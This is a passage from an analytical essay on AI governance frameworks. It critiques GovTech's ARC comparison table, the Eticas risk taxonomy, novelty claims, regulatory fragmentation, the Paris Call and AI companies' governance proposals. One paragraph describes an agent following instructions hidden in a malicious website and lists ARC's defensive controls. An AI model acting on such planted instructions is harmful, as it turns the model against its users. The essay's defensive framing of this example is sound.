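- Dimensional Governance, an academic proposal to tighten oversight as systems gain autonomy
- a guide to attacks on agents from OWASP, a software security community
- Google's SAIF 2.0, a set of security principles
- MAESTRO, a layered security model from the Cloud Security Alliance

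The page uses seven criteria, but only three of them put the frameworks in any kind of order.

| Criterion | ARC | Rivals that do as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptiveness | Medium–high | EU AI Act (high), OWASP (medium–high) |
| Coverage of agentic AI | Strong | OWASP, Google, MAESTRO (all strong) |
| Evidence | Concepts and worked examples | OWASP, Google, MAESTRO (all based on practical experience) |

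OWASP's guide does at least as well as ARC on all three of these criteria. The other four are audience, unit of analysis, typical artifacts (the documents a framework produces) and how users select controls. They describe how a framework works, so they can't be used to rank frameworks.

GovTech's comparison still favours ARC in its unit of analysis. ARC analyses capabilities together with components and system design, and GovTech describes some rivals by how far they depart from this. It calls Dimensional Governance a "conceptual lens rather than concrete system components" and Google's approach "strategic rather than granular component analysis". Both descriptions may be accurate, but they use ARC's way of dividing up the problem as the standard. A comparison by OWASP might have made ARC look vague about attacks.

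Coverage of agentic AI is a fairer criterion for readers who need to manage agents, but it puts two of the existing frameworks at a disadvantage. NIST wrote its 2023 guide for AI in general, and the EU AI Act regulates every kind of AI system. Their weak entries show that a company needs something more specific for its agents, but not that NIST or the EU failed at what they were trying to do.

The colours add another judgement. Green means "strong/desirable", yellow means "moderate/conceptual" and red means "limited/general", so a framework can look deficient for being general, even though a regulator of many industries may want a general framework. The key also applies to every row, including purely descriptive ones such as intended audience, where it is hard to see how one entry could be stronger than another.

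The wording of the cells can have a similar effect. Neither ARC nor NIST's guide is binding or certifiable. ARC's column presents this as freedom from "heavy certification overhead", while NIST's column gives it as part of the reason for a "low" rating on prescriptiveness.

The NIST column covers only version 1.0 of the guide. Dhiman notes that NIST added a profile for generative AI, with more than 200 suggested actions, in July 2024. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which deals with agents' identity and permissions, according to *Beyond Task Success* (2026). NIST might still compare unfavorably with ARC if the column included this work, but readers would know what they were comparing.

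GovTech gives no date for the comparison, so readers can't tell whether it leaves out newer rivals by choice. One close rival, *AGENTSAFE* (December 2025), also starts by profiling an agent's capabilities. ARC came out several months earlier, so *AGENTSAFE* doesn't disprove ARC's claim to a novel approach, but an up-to-date comparison needs a column for it.

At least one cell seems to be wrong. GovTech lists "AIMS scope" and management reviews among the documents that the EU AI Act requires. An AIMS is an AI management system, the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't in the comparison. Someone who works with the Act would probably have noticed this.

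The version of the table in Khoo and colleagues' paper compares ARC with only three rivals, which they attribute to lack of space, but it adds a row for gaps. The only gap listed for ARC is that it "would benefit from empirical evaluation", and the table shows that none of the three rivals has had a formal evaluation either. The gaps listed for the rivals are more specific. OWASP's guide, for instance, has little on governance processes. But OWASP wrote it for security engineers who need to know how attackers might exploit an agent, not to help companies design approval processes.

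GovTech deserves credit for stating on the web page that ARC has no formal evaluation and no data from deployed systems. It also explains when to choose each alternative, and suggests combining ARC with OWASP's guide for its threat analysis and adversarial testing. Another combination it suggests uses Google's principles, OWASP's threats and MAESTRO's layers, without ARC. This advice is probably more useful to most readers than the colours. The claim that ARC offers a practical way to carry out the AI Act's requirements is weaker, because the page doesn't link any ARC control to an article of the Act.

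### Eticas puts one question to every rival

In July 2026, Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, published a list of AI risks called *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. In it, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) ask whether each framework they review explains how to measure the risks it names or only lists them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository only lists risks, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that it was never meant to do more. They also credit the two existing frameworks that go furthest beyond listing risks. AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks from laws and company policies, comes with a benchmark for testing models, and IBM's AI Risk Atlas comes with software that automates some of the work.

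The review asks one question, which makes it easier to check than seven coloured rows, but the question is still based on what Eticas built. The test also becomes stricter during the review. AIR 2024 leads to measurements, so it seems to pass the original test, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that its benchmark covers the safety of models and not audits of whole systems in context. They also object that IBM's tools detect risks without grading them.

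Eticas's own published example is also a test of a model. It uses results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from 2023, in which an early version of GPT-4 had email addresses in its context. The model revealed none when it had seen no example of such a leak, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines the grade, which is an E.

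The conversion into a grade is the new part, and its thresholds are a first attempt that Eticas expects to refine. Galdon Clavell and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark stands in for a live audit. They ran the whole process on risks from two of the taxonomy's ten categories. This is good evidence that someone can follow the method from start to finish, but it doesn't show that the grades are right or that other auditors would agree with them.

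The best part of the paper is its check of the Eticas taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues used to find categories missing from their own list. The taxonomy covers seven areas directly and four partly, and it misses intellectual property. Coverage is 58% if only direct matches count and 92% if partial ones do too. The researchers tell users to find another framework for copyright and patents, which is more helpful than claiming a weak match.

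Even so, an outside check would have helped. In a table that maps the taxonomy to 18 frameworks, the MIT Repository has no match under agentic AI, although half of that category concerns multi-agent systems and the Repository has a subdomain for those risks. According to the text, the only frameworks that cover agentic AI directly date from 2025 or later, but the table gives AIR 2024 a close match. These slips matter because Galdon Clavell and colleagues present limited coverage of agents as one of their main findings. The finding may well hold for binding law, which has only weak matches in the table.

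They disclose Eticas's commercial interest. But the company has published only 32 of the 70 subcategories, so outsiders can't check the rest.

### Five things "new" can mean

"Novel" can describe at least five different achievements, each of which changes a comparison table in its own way and needs its own proof.

| What is new | What changes in the table | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| An element | Union coverage rises | A dated search that finds no earlier example |
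| A combination | The best single-framework coverage rises, but union coverage doesn't | The source of each part, and a benefit from having them together |
| More precise detail | A score rises in a row that already had an entry | The old and new passages side by side |
| An audience | Coverage rises for one kind of company or person | Members of that audience using it successfully |
| Evidence | Nothing, unless the table has a row for evidence | Published methods and results, preferably from outsiders |

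Proposal D, the hypothetical framework, had a new element because it covered labour effects and A, B and C did not. A proposal can also combine existing elements in a new way without adding any. Suppose three frameworks each cover a different two of six topics, and a proposal covers all six. The best coverage by a single framework rises from 33% to 100%, though every topic already had a rule. Such a proposal could save a company a lot of reading, but it doesn't fill a gap in the rules.

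Khoo and colleagues present ARC's focus on capabilities as new, but that broad claim is hard to defend because Anthropic's safety policy has tied safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities since 2023. Khoo and colleagues also cite a UK AI Security Institute proposal to base levels of control on capabilities. In ARC, "capabilities" refers more narrowly to what a whole system can do with its tools, so the new element is at most a way of organising risks around those actions.

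ARC has a better claim to precise detail. For example, an agent may follow instructions hidden in a malicious website. ARC lists three controls for this risk: guardrails that detect such attacks, filters on web content, and search tools that return structured results so the agent doesn't have to scrape pages. An author could list these beside whatever a rival framework recommends so readers can compare them.

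ARC may also serve a new audience. Khoo and colleagues consider the threat modelling in the security frameworks too complex for developers without security training. That is plausible, but proving it would require giving such developers both ARC and OWASP's guide and seeing which they can use correctly.

### Claims to be first

In January 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched another framework for AI agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents.

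Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a law firm's note, then broadened the claim by calling IMDA's framework the world's first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. But GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the home page for ARC, dates from the previous July. IMDA's framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

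Baker McKenzie's version is therefore wrong, and the counterexample comes from the same government. The ministry's version is harder to refute because it depends on what counts as "comprehensive". Withers, also a law firm, was more careful in *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026), which described the framework as one of the first comprehensive policy responses.

*A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) measured how often reports of medical trials cite earlier trials of the same treatment. It used 227 meta-analyses, which pool such trials, to identify what each of 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004 could have cited. The median trial cited 21% of the earlier ones. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number of citations was two, however many earlier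 trials there were.

Some of these papers also claimed to be first. Science News' *Citation amnesia*, an early report on the study, gave figures for the 15 papers that cited the smallest share of earlier trials and the 15 that cited the largest. Four papers in the first group and one in the second wrongly claimed to be the first trial of their kind. The numbers are small, but poor searching and claims of novelty seem to go together.

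There may be innocent reasons for the missing citations. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that journals limit the number of references, and that the one that published this study allowed at most 75. Robinson and Goodman couldn't establish why authors left trials out, and some authors may have considered those trials when planning their own. However, a limit on references doesn't explain why a paper would falsely claim to be first.

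Citation habits can improve. Among the 4,003 trials covered by *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, the share that cited an earlier systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% since 2020.

Promotional language has spread too. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) searched four decades of PubMed titles and abstracts for 25 positive words, including "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented". The share of records with at least one rose from 2.0% in 1974–1980 to 17.5% in 2014. Neutral words showed no such increase, and the same positive words became only 46% more common in books between 1975 and 2009. The researchers didn't study the words in context, and they concede that science may have improved enough to deserve some of the praise.

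*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* supports this with a larger count. In 2.4 million abstracts of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the frequency of "novel" rose by 803% between 1985 and 2020. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that such abstracts also tend to get more public attention, which gives authors a reason to write this way. All these figures come from science and medicine, so the rates for AI governance papers could be quite different.

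### Rewriting "no existing framework addresses X"

Suppose ARC's authors had written, "No existing framework addresses the risks of AI agents." GovTech's own table would refute this, because it rates three rivals as strong on agents. An author who had checked current versions of all seven frameworks could write instead:

"We compared the seven frameworks listed below, in the versions in force on 1 December 2026. Four give detailed guidance on agents. Of these, only ARC selects controls according to the agent's capabilities. Outside this list, *AGENTSAFE* (December 2025) also starts from a capability profile."

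This is less exciting, but a reader can check every part of it. It gives the date and the documents, replaces "addresses" with something specific, and names the closest existing framework. Someone who finds an earlier example can correct one sentence without arguing about the whole field.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues come fairly close to this standard. They claim that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first openly published audit taxonomy with a documented and benchmark-tested path from risks to graded findings. The words "openly published" matter because other audit firms keep their methods private, so outsiders can't tell what those firms have already done. The claim would be stronger if they had described how they searched for comparable taxonomies.

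A novelty claim limited to named documents can still mislead if it leaves out the closest rivals. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (October 2026) says that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and an OWASP list of security risks don't prescribe a unified model for governing agents while they run. That may be true of all four, but none of them is a close rival. Ten months earlier, *AGENTSAFE* had already combined controls at the design stage with controls on running agents.

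### Rules for the comparison table

1. Include rows on which the proposal loses. ARC's table could have asked whether an authority can enforce the framework, or whether it deals with job losses. If a proposal wins every row, its author probably took the rows from the proposal.
2. Start with the closest rivals. If there is room for only three columns, they should go to the frameworks most likely to make the proposal unnecessary.
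3. Use current versions, including any supplements, and print their dates. IMDA's framework had reached version 1.5 by May 2026, four months after its launch.
4. Ask each rival's authors to check their column, and print any disagreement that remains. Many won't answer, as Saeri and colleagues found when they emailed companies about their coding, so an outsider who knows the rival well should check the column too.
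5. Publish the search, as for any claim that a rule is missing, and list the candidates it turned up that didn't make it into the table. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's post wanted journals to require a statement that authors had searched the literature. Another replied that the idea of a "topic" is too vague for such a rule. Printing the search terms largely avoids that problem, because readers can judge for themselves whether the terms were broad enough.
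6. Keep colours for rows with a real order, and explain what each colour means in that row.

It is reasonable to judge a framework on the problem it was built for. A company that wants to keep an agent from deleting its files doesn't need a theory of the labour market, so the designer of a framework for agents might object to its being marked down for ignoring job losses. The author can label such topics as out of scope.

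But existing frameworks must be allowed to limit their scope too. If ARC can leave out job losses, OWASP's guide can leave out approval processes, and neither omission should be listed as a gap. The conclusion must also stay within the scope of the comparison. A table about managing agents can support the claim that ARC suits that job better than NIST's general guide, but not that NIST's guide is incomplete.

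The criteria also have to come from the problem rather than from the proposed solution. Whether a framework helps a team find out what could go wrong with its agent is a fair criterion for all seven, whereas whether it organises risks by capability only measures how closely it resembles ARC. To apply the first criterion, researchers could plant known faults in an agent, give one group of developers ARC and another OWASP's guide, and count the faults each group finds. The group using ARC could find fewer faults, so finding more would be good evidence in ARC's favour.

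## What the comparisons show about how AI governance is divided

A table comparing an author's new framework with a handful of others is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Broader comparisons have covered how closely national rules match, who has joined which initiative, and whether people who study or campaign about AI's harms work together.

### What the rules require

Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, has followed AI rules and their enforcement since January 2021. It had recorded over 600 developments by June 2024, and its November 2026 study draws on 1,756 developments. The study covers 84 rulebooks from 19 jurisdictions, with 935 requirements in total. It also examines nine international frameworks and ten concerns.

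All nine international frameworks deal with transparency, data governance and bias, but they differ on consumer protection. None of them includes licensing or registration, which some national rules require.

The lack of international rules on licensing may be deliberate. A licence needs an authority that can grant and revoke it, and international principles mostly leave such choices to governments. But without common rules on what an application should contain, a company that needs permission in two countries may have to prepare two applications. Anyone who compared only international frameworks would report licensing as a gap, although some countries already have rules on it.

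Frameworks that share a heading can also impose different duties under it. In its 2024 study, Digital Policy Alert compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and found 74 different requirements. Only data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation about the AI system appear in all seven jurisdictions. These closely match the three concerns that all nine international frameworks share in the newer study. The common core is probably real, since it appears in both national rules and international texts, but the same organisation did both studies, so the second isn't independent confirmation.

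Outside that core the rules differ a lot. Over a third of the 74 requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions. One reason is that governments use different kinds of law to carry out the same principle. For example, they carry out the OECD's principle of transparency and explainability through rules on regulatory compliance, consumer protection and content moderation. One country could make companies file documents with a regulator, another could require notices to customers, and a third could require labels on AI-generated videos, yet all three would be marked as covering transparency.

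The published counts give only a range for how much of the list an average jurisdiction covers. With 74 requirements and seven jurisdictions, there are 518 cells, and the three requirements found in every jurisdiction fill 21 of them. The rare requirements are assumed here to number 25, just over a third of the list.

- If each rare requirement appears in one jurisdiction and each of the other 46 in three, the total is 184 cells, or 36%.
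- If each rare requirement appears in two and the other 46 in six, the total is 347 cells, or 67%.

So the average jurisdiction has between about a third and two-thirds of the requirements. The average document in the AI Risk Repository covers 33% of subdomains, which is near the bottom of that range, though the repository lists risks rather than requirements.

The two studies can't show a trend, even though the number of uses counted rose from 744 in the 2024 study to 935 in the 2026 study. The 2024 total is more than the 518 possible pairings of that study's 74 requirements with its jurisdictions, so the study must have counted some requirements more than once within a jurisdiction. It found about 68 uses per rulebook, compared with 11 in the 2026 study, so either the studies counted different things or the added rulebooks are much shorter.

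The newer study also warns that a wider corpus would raise its counts for labour and intellectual property. Like the general laws that AGORA leaves out, much of the law on work and copyright doesn't mention AI, so the low counts are poor evidence that workers and authors lack protection.

AI governance looks fragmented in content. Jurisdictions have different requirements and often attach different duties to the same principle. The evidence can't show that any concern is absent everywhere, because it relies on a list drawn from existing rules. Some of the differences are just variety, and Digital Policy Alert points out that governments are still experimenting and can learn from each other. A rule that exists in only one country directly burdens only the companies that operate there.

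### Who has joined

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 are about 61% of the UN's members.

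The count depends heavily on which initiatives are included. The sample left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all its member states endorsed, because UNESCO belongs to the UN system. Adding it would have reduced the number of excluded countries to almost none. The figure of 118 is therefore good evidence that a few wealthy countries dominated the groups they had set up for themselves, but not that 118 countries had no AI rules, since a country can pass its own laws without joining an international initiative.

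International meetings on AI governance have become more frequent since 2024. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* listed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance among that year's events. A UN forum can give more countries a say, but discussions alone don't create obligations.

Smaller groups have continued to issue their own texts. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Two months later, some AI companies and a much smaller group of governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

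It is hard to establish who signed the Paris Call because two government lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists ten companies and six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

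According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements, which might explain the extra countries. But the Dutch page gives 9 November as the signing date for everyone on its list, and late endorsements wouldn't explain a missing company. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had called for closer cooperation on AI safety but hadn't signed. Until the lists agree, a count of members should give the number as six to nine and name the source of each figure.

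Even the text of a single statement can vary between copies. The copy of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on the French president's website and the Dutch copy both list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. Someone coding the statement for mentions of verification could therefore get different results depending on which copy they used.

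The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 involves a rather different set of companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names six that have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| Companies | Paris Call | Among the six in the White House plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | yes | yes |
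| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia | yes | no |
| Sakana AI | on the Canadian list only | no |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | no | yes |

Only two of these 14 companies appear on both sides, and none of the 14 is Chinese. Governments are also divided. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

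Both agreements provide for outsiders to check what companies do. The White House plan sets a date for hiring the auditors, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. In the Paris Call, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but it sets no date. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Stanciuc notes that the Paris text has no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complains that it lacks enforcement power.

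Only Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed both to a deadline for hiring an auditor and to the Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms. Google has agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year but hasn't made the Paris promise. Microsoft has made that promise but isn't among the six companies with a deadline for an auditor. Each might still do what it hasn't promised, under its own policies or the law. A table that combined the two agreements would show both topics as covered and hide these gaps.

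This is fragmentation of membership, and the evidence for it is clearer than the evidence on content. The Paris Call mentions several earlier initiatives, including the Hiroshima Process, the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit, and the September call for control of frontier AI. It also promises a common framework that builds on existing ones, but it doesn't link any of its own promises to those in the earlier initiatives.

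The Paris Call goes least far on joint emergency response. Its signers call rapid alert systems essential, but they recognise only the value of "exploring" whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Merely mentioning such a mechanism doesn't fill the gap in cross-border crisis coordination, even for the countries that signed.

### Researchers, companies and campaigners

Research on AI's harms has two main camps. AI safety researchers mostly focus on keeping powerful systems under control and preventing catastrophes, while AI ethics researchers mostly focus on bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. Some people in AI ethics argue that worrying about speculative disasters takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. People in AI safety often complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to act on. If the two camps rarely work together,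 each may help write frameworks that leave out the other's concerns.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

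Each paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper that scored 1 was labelled pure safety, one that scored 0 was labelled pure ethics, and anything in between was labelled mixed. About 45% were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed. Authors were labelled in the same way, based on all their papers together.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people from the same field. It was 83.1%, and they conclude that the two fields are deeply insular.

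The separation is probably real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side. But under its definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because that paper would need a score of both 1 and 0, so homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%.

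The analysis most likely assigned each mixed author to either the safety camp or the ethics camp, because the other published figures fit if every author counted belongs to one of the two. Safety authors have 73.5% of their links within their own camp, and ethics authors have 68.2%. For every 100 links between the camps, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. So about 491 of every 591 links are within a camp, which matches the published 83.1%. If mixed authors were assigned this way, many of the people counted in the headline figure used the vocabulary of both fields.

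Co-authors' labels also aren't independent. Any two co-authors share at least one paper, and its score counts towards both labels, so the two are more likely to be put in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks this built-in connection. The real network was therefore bound to look more divided than the shuffled ones.

A second network in the same study largely avoids this. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's score depends only on its own keywords. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with the roughly 52% expected if links formed without regard to camp, given how many links each side has. Researchers therefore tend to stay on one side, but many cross over.

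The evidence that only a few people connect the camps is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, compared with 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. For the top 5%, the figures are 88.1% and 86.4%. Most of this concentration would therefore exist even without the camps, because a few people write papers with a great many others. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1%'s share to zero, but it does the same in the shuffled networks.

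A simpler measure shows a clearer, though modest, gap. Within five steps through the network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The sample leaves out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, where the camps may mix more or less than they do at conferences.

Roytburg and Miller also say the divide has fragmented governance. Their examples are the International AI Safety Report, which they say largely neglects bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation, which doesn't deal with long-term catastrophic risks. In Franklin's matrix, company safety policies similarly score well on control but close to zero on social and economic risks. But the network contains no governance frameworks, so it can't show that the divide among researchers caused this pattern, and companies have their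 own reasons for saying little about job losses.

So the study is evidence of weak links between two groups of people. It doesn't show that any concern is absent, since both groups publish thousands of papers, and it provides little information about how well the resulting rules fit together.

Companies disagree with each other too. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public proposals of five large AI developers.

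| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a release | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would become the main testing body; nothing on whether it could block a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
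| Microsoft | A new regulator would license models | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release; the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

A topic table would understate the disagreement over outside checks, because its row for them would have four ticks and only one empty cell. The middle column shows that Anthropic wants an agency with the power to stop a dangerous model, while Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. A crosswalk can't reconcile these two positions, because the companies understand each other's proposals but want different things.

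AI companies disagree on whether fragmentation is a problem. Anthropic opposes a federal law that would override state laws unless it is at least as strict as the company's own proposal. OpenAI sees state laws as steps towards a national standard. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Google seems to defer to federal authority on national security, but doesn't take an explicit position on overriding state laws.

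Some of the sources for these positions are old or limited. Microsoft's is a blueprint from 2023, so it may not reflect what the company wants now. Meta's is a single essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The essay doesn't mention external audits, so Meta's cell is empty, even though Meta is one of the six companies that have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

A table of the five proposals shows open disagreement. This isn't fragmentation of AI rules, because none of the proposals is a rule, but it could become fragmentation if different governments adopted different companies' plans.

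*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance that campaigners and experts published between July and October 2026.

| Letter | Who organised it | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier AI companies, with support from two nonprofits | 1,386 |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers | Over 200 |
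| Trust Needs Evidence | Researchers at two US think tanks, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance | MAP-AI, a project on wider participation in AI governance | 84 |

All four letters respond at least partly to the speed of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential, and three call for shared standards. But their priorities differ. Pacing the Frontier asks the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. Two of the others focus on the conditions for outside evaluation. Centering Human Rights, whose signers come mainly from outside the wealthy West, also objects that competition between companies and countries makes existing inequalities worse.

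Some of the agreement exists because the headings are broad. "Independent oversight" covers both a government that slows down development and a laboratory that lets in outside testers, and someone could support one and oppose the other.

Pielemeier concludes that the field lacks coordination, because the letters appeared at about the same time, their organisers worked independently, and few people signed more than one. The small overlap is weak evidence, because about three-quarters of all the signatures are on Pacing the Frontier, a statement by company employees, most of whom wouldn't naturally belong on a letter from academics or human rights groups. The separate organising is better evidence, but people with different jobs and worries would be expected to respond separately to the same news. Pielemeier also has a stake in the comparison, since the organisation he directs, the Global Network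 Initiative, co-leads the project that issued the human rights letter.

The four open letters impose no duties, so they can't subject a company to conflicting rules. They are evidence that different kinds of people want oversight and missed some opportunities to ask for it together. They are also a reason to doubt that lack of concern is the main obstacle. Within a four-month period, employees, testers, think tanks and human rights groups all asked for independent oversight, but the Paris Call, which came shortly afterwards, made outside evaluation of companies' models depend on what is "appropriate".

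## What fragmentation costs, and proposals for connecting frameworks

Separate AI rules can waste time, cause harm or do good. A company that writes the same incident report twice loses a few days. It has a much bigger problem if it can't obey one rule without breaking another. But countries can benefit from separate rules when one tries out a testing rule and others copy it only if it works. Evidence that AI governance is fragmented therefore doesn't show whether anyone is worse off for it.

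### Three types of fragmentation

Researchers who study environmental treaties have argued about fragmentation for decades. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) uses "fragmentation" as a neutral term, because every field of international policy is fragmented to some degree. It distinguishes three types by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the important countries support the same institutions. The paper long predates the current AI rules, so the last column below applies its criteria to AI.

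| Type | How the institutions fit together | Environmental example | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core institution includes almost all countries and sets principles for the rest | Ozone treaties | EU AI Act and its standards, within Europe only |
| Cooperative | Loose connections and no open conflict; some important countries stay outside | UN climate convention and Kyoto Protocol | OECD principles and Hiroshima Process |
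| Conflictive | Few connections, conflicting norms and rival supporters | Rules on plant genetic resources | China's rules on chatbot content and commitments elsewhere to democratic values |

No worldwide AI arrangement is synergistic. The EU comes closest because one law applies in all its member states and the supporting standards, most of them unfinished, have to fit that law. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) uses the EU as an example of centralised AI governance and contrasts it with the sector-by-sector approach in the United States.

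The OECD principles and the Hiroshima Process fit the cooperative type well. The G7 took up AI in 2016 at Japan's suggestion and passed the work to the OECD. The G20 then used the OECD's 2019 principles for its own declaration, and the OECD later built the reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, but it signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

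Norms conflict over what chatbots may write. China requires generated content to be consistent with Communist Party doctrine, while *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025) describes global governance efforts that aim for AI that respects democratic values and fundamental freedoms. No single chatbot can fully do both. But a developer can offer different versions in different markets, so the conflict makes compliance more expensive but still possible.

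Biermann and colleagues found no convincing arguments for conflictive fragmentation. They concluded that cooperative fragmentation has significant drawbacks and benefits, and that synergistic fragmentation is often a realistic second best to a single universal system. These conclusions come from a review of other researchers' arguments, mostly about climate policy, so they are a sensible starting point for AI but don't measure the drawbacks of fragmentation in AI governance.

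Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* defines a regime complex as a group of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Such complexes contain many legal inconsistencies because negotiators rarely coordinate one institution's rules closely with overlapping rules elsewhere. American state laws on AI don't form a regime complex in this sense, since Congress could override them. No authority stands above the EU AI Act, the Hiroshima code and China's rules, so an inconsistency among those three can last until those who wrote the rules remove it.

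The ozone and climate treaties show how much damage an inconsistency can do. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. As *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recounts, governments took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment that dealt with the problem. Throughout that time, a table comparing the topics the treaties covered would have marked both ozone and climate as covered, without showing the conflict between them.

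### One central body or a network

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as placing an issue under a single umbrella body. They see two clear advantages. A central body has more power over governments and other institutions. It is also cheaper to run and take part in, because countries and campaigners don't have to send people to many separate meetings.

Their main example of a central body's power is the World Trade Organization. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. This is good evidence that a central body can keep rules consistent, but it also shows that an AI agency devoted mainly to trade or innovation could similarly discourage other institutions from writing safety rules.

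*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings think tank, argues that AI changes too fast and raises too many different issues for one body to handle. It proposes a "network of networks" in which groups such as the G7, the OECD and the standards bodies would each do what they are best placed to do, and if one stalled, the others would carry on.

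The Brookings paper cites the internet as a precedent for governing AI without a central body. That precedent has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Internet standards mostly settle how machines exchange data, while AI rules also have to settle political questions, such as who may release a dangerous model. Engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy protection after it was already in use, which would be a bad way to handle severe AI risks. Brookings discloses that its donors include Meta and Microsoft, which both have a stake in how strict a global regulator would be, and says that donations don't influence its findings.

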